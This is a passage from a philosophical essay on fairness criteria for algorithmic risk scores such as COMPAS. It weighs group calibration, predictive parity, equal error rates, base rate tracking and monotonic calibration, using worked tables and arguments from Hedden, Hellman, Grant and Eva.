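At each estimate, men and women are equally likely to be qualified, so the estimates have group calibration. The yes/no verdicts, however, violate predictive parity. Group calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, and Hedden's coins can violate it too. Our acceptance of the committee may show that fairness does not require predictive parity, but not that we would accept a numerical score that meant an 84% probability for a man and 27% for a woman.

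Lippert-Rasmussen could answer that the committee reports only verdicts, and that for a score with two values, group calibration and predictive parity are the same. But a manager who sees only the verdicts has a strong reason to prefer men, since a man who passed is three times as likely to be qualified as a woman who passed. An audit of the committee would not reveal what the manager does with its verdicts. Judges who receive a risk score without the reasons behind it are in the same position as the manager.

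### No preference, no complaint

Lippert-Rasmussen also adapts an argument against requiring equal error rates into one against requiring calibration. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. A court may detain a Black defendant who would not have reoffended, but COMPAS would have given a white defendant with the same answers the same score. As far as the procedure is concerned, the Black defendant therefore has no reason to prefer to have been white, and so has no complaint about the procedure.

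Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the same reasoning applies to the hiring committee. An unqualified man has a 10% chance of passing and would have the same chance if he were a woman, so he has no complaint about the lack of calibration.

The argument may justify some scores that are unfair. Suppose a score ignores sex and overstates women's risk, as COMPAS overstated it relative to men's in Broward County. A woman who scores 7 would also have scored 7 as a man with the same record, so she has no reason to wish she had been a man. But she can still complain that the court treats her as more dangerous than the available evidence suggests, and this complaint does not depend on how she would have been scored as a man.

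Finally, Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that a lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing unless it reflects different base rates. This exception could cover the score that overstates women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men. Lippert-Rasmussen rejects only the claim that fairness requires calibration, and accepts that a lack of calibration can be evidence of bias, especially where base rates are equal. The argument also doesn't show that courts should adjust scores by race, since courts also have to consider public safety and their own legitimacy.

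### Error rates and the person who would not have reoffended

Hedden thinks a person who would not have reoffended is owed a score that is as good a guide to risk for their group as for any other, but not an equal chance of avoiding detention. Supporters of equal error rates think this leaves out what matters most to that person.

The law professor Deborah Hellman argues that calibration is the wrong kind of measure. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, holds that equal predictive accuracy tells a judge what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Her invented example has 100 Black and 100 white people who are seeking parole:

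| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, would reoffend | 60 | 16 |
| High risk, would not reoffend | 20 | 5 |
| Low risk, would reoffend | 6 | 22 |
| Low risk, would not reoffend | 14 | 57 |

Among people labeled high-risk, the label is correct for 75% of Black people and 76% of white people. But among people who would not reoffend, 59% of Black people get that label, compared with 8% of white people. The tool makes 20 false positives and six false negatives among Black people, and five false positives and 22 false negatives among white people.

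Hellman thinks a person who would not have reoffended is owed a system that weighs wrongful detention against mistaken release in the same way for every race. The ratio of these two errors may show whether a system does this, but it also depends on base rates, so an unequal ratio is evidence of unfairness but is not itself unfair. It may indicate that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice. Hellman would prefer to make the tool more accurate, which might involve using race to decide which other facts to count. For instance, unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

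Her division between belief and action is too sharp to justify excluding calibration from fairness. If judges detain people because they believe them dangerous, a score that overstates one group's risk will lead to harsher treatment of that group. Loi and Heitz's film case supports the same point, since Bob's false beliefs harm him.

The philosopher David Gray Grant defends the stronger claim that fairness requires equalized odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant's concern is that living in a poor neighbourhood predicts reoffending, so a poor person who is in fact unlikely to reoffend has trouble standing out from others in the same position. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness" and holds that such a person is owed the same chance of a correct classification as a similarly safe person from a richer group.

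This complaint does not arise in Hedden's example, because the label on a coin gives all the facts about its chance of landing heads, and nobody is destined to get tails before the toss. But a defendant may already have firmly decided to obey the law while their record still suggests a high risk of reoffending. Grant's argument is strongest for these defendants. If a court cannot identify them, however, it can usually equalize error rates only by using different thresholds for different groups or by making some decisions at random, which is unfair to people with equal measured risk.

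The importance of error rates also depends on what happens to people who receive high scores, which calibration does not measure. A false positive that sends someone to jail is a serious wrong, but one that leads to an offer of housing or drug treatment may benefit the person.

### Eva on base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva agrees with Hedden that fairness depends on how well scores reflect the facts, but disagrees about which criterion expresses this. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva holds that group calibration is not sufficient for fairness and that base rate tracking is at least necessary. Base rate tracking compares groups' average scores with their base rates. Eva appeals to the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

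The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone shares this intuition. Airports screen every passenger's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people think this is fair because everyone is screened equally.

Base rate tracking constrains only group averages, so a person who would not have reoffended could still get a score that is far too high. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), Eva later argued that base rate tracking is closely related to a well-known definition of individual fairness, under which similar people must get similar scores, and that it avoids some of that definition's problems.

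### Is monotonic calibration about fairness or usefulness?

None of these writers says fairness requires monotonic calibration. It looks more like a condition of usefulness, since a court that wants to prevent the most crime per detention needs the riskiest people to have the highest scores. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. The same objection could also be made to monotonic calibration.

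To help separate the two questions, the table reverses the order of the scores in the original four-score example, in one case for everyone and in the other only for group B. In both cases, the court detains everyone with a score of 3 or 4. The figures are the shares of people who would reoffend if free.

| Score | A: detained | A: released | B: detained | B: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 67% | 29% | 71% | 33% |
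| Backwards for everyone | 29% | 67% | 33% | 71% |
| Backwards for B only | 67% | 29% | 33% | 71% |

When the score is backwards for everyone, group calibration still holds, so neither group can complain that a score corresponds to a different risk for its members. But the detained people can complain that the court locks them up for being dangerous while it releases people who are more dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a complaint non-comparative when it concerns what the person was due, regardless of how others fared. Some philosophers would call the detention unjust and reserve "unfair" for comparisons between people, but on either usage the court has wronged the people it detained.

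When the score is backwards only for group B, high scores go to the more dangerous members of group A but the less dangerous members of group B. People in group B can then complain both that the score is backwards for them and that it fails them because of their group. The score violates group calibration and within-group monotonicity. It also violates monotonic calibration, because the reoffending rate in the whole population is 50% at every score. Requiring equal false positive rates would not reliably detect this wrong, because group B's false positive rate is 50% whether its scores are in the correct order or backwards.

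The two faults also need different remedies. A court that knows a score is backwards for everyone can reverse the scale without knowing any defendant's group. If the score is backwards only for group B, the court has to take group membership into account or stop using the score.

Monotonic calibration is therefore a poor test of fairness between groups. It can fail when both groups are treated alike, and it can hold for the whole population even when the score ranks people's risk incorrectly within every group, as in the pooled-rise example. Within-group monotonicity is closer to a fairness criterion because it protects each group's safer members from being detained in place of its more dangerous ones. But a violation does not always indicate discrimination. If the ranking is wrong only in a small group, this may be due to chance, or the developer may have had too few records of that group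 and not looked for more.
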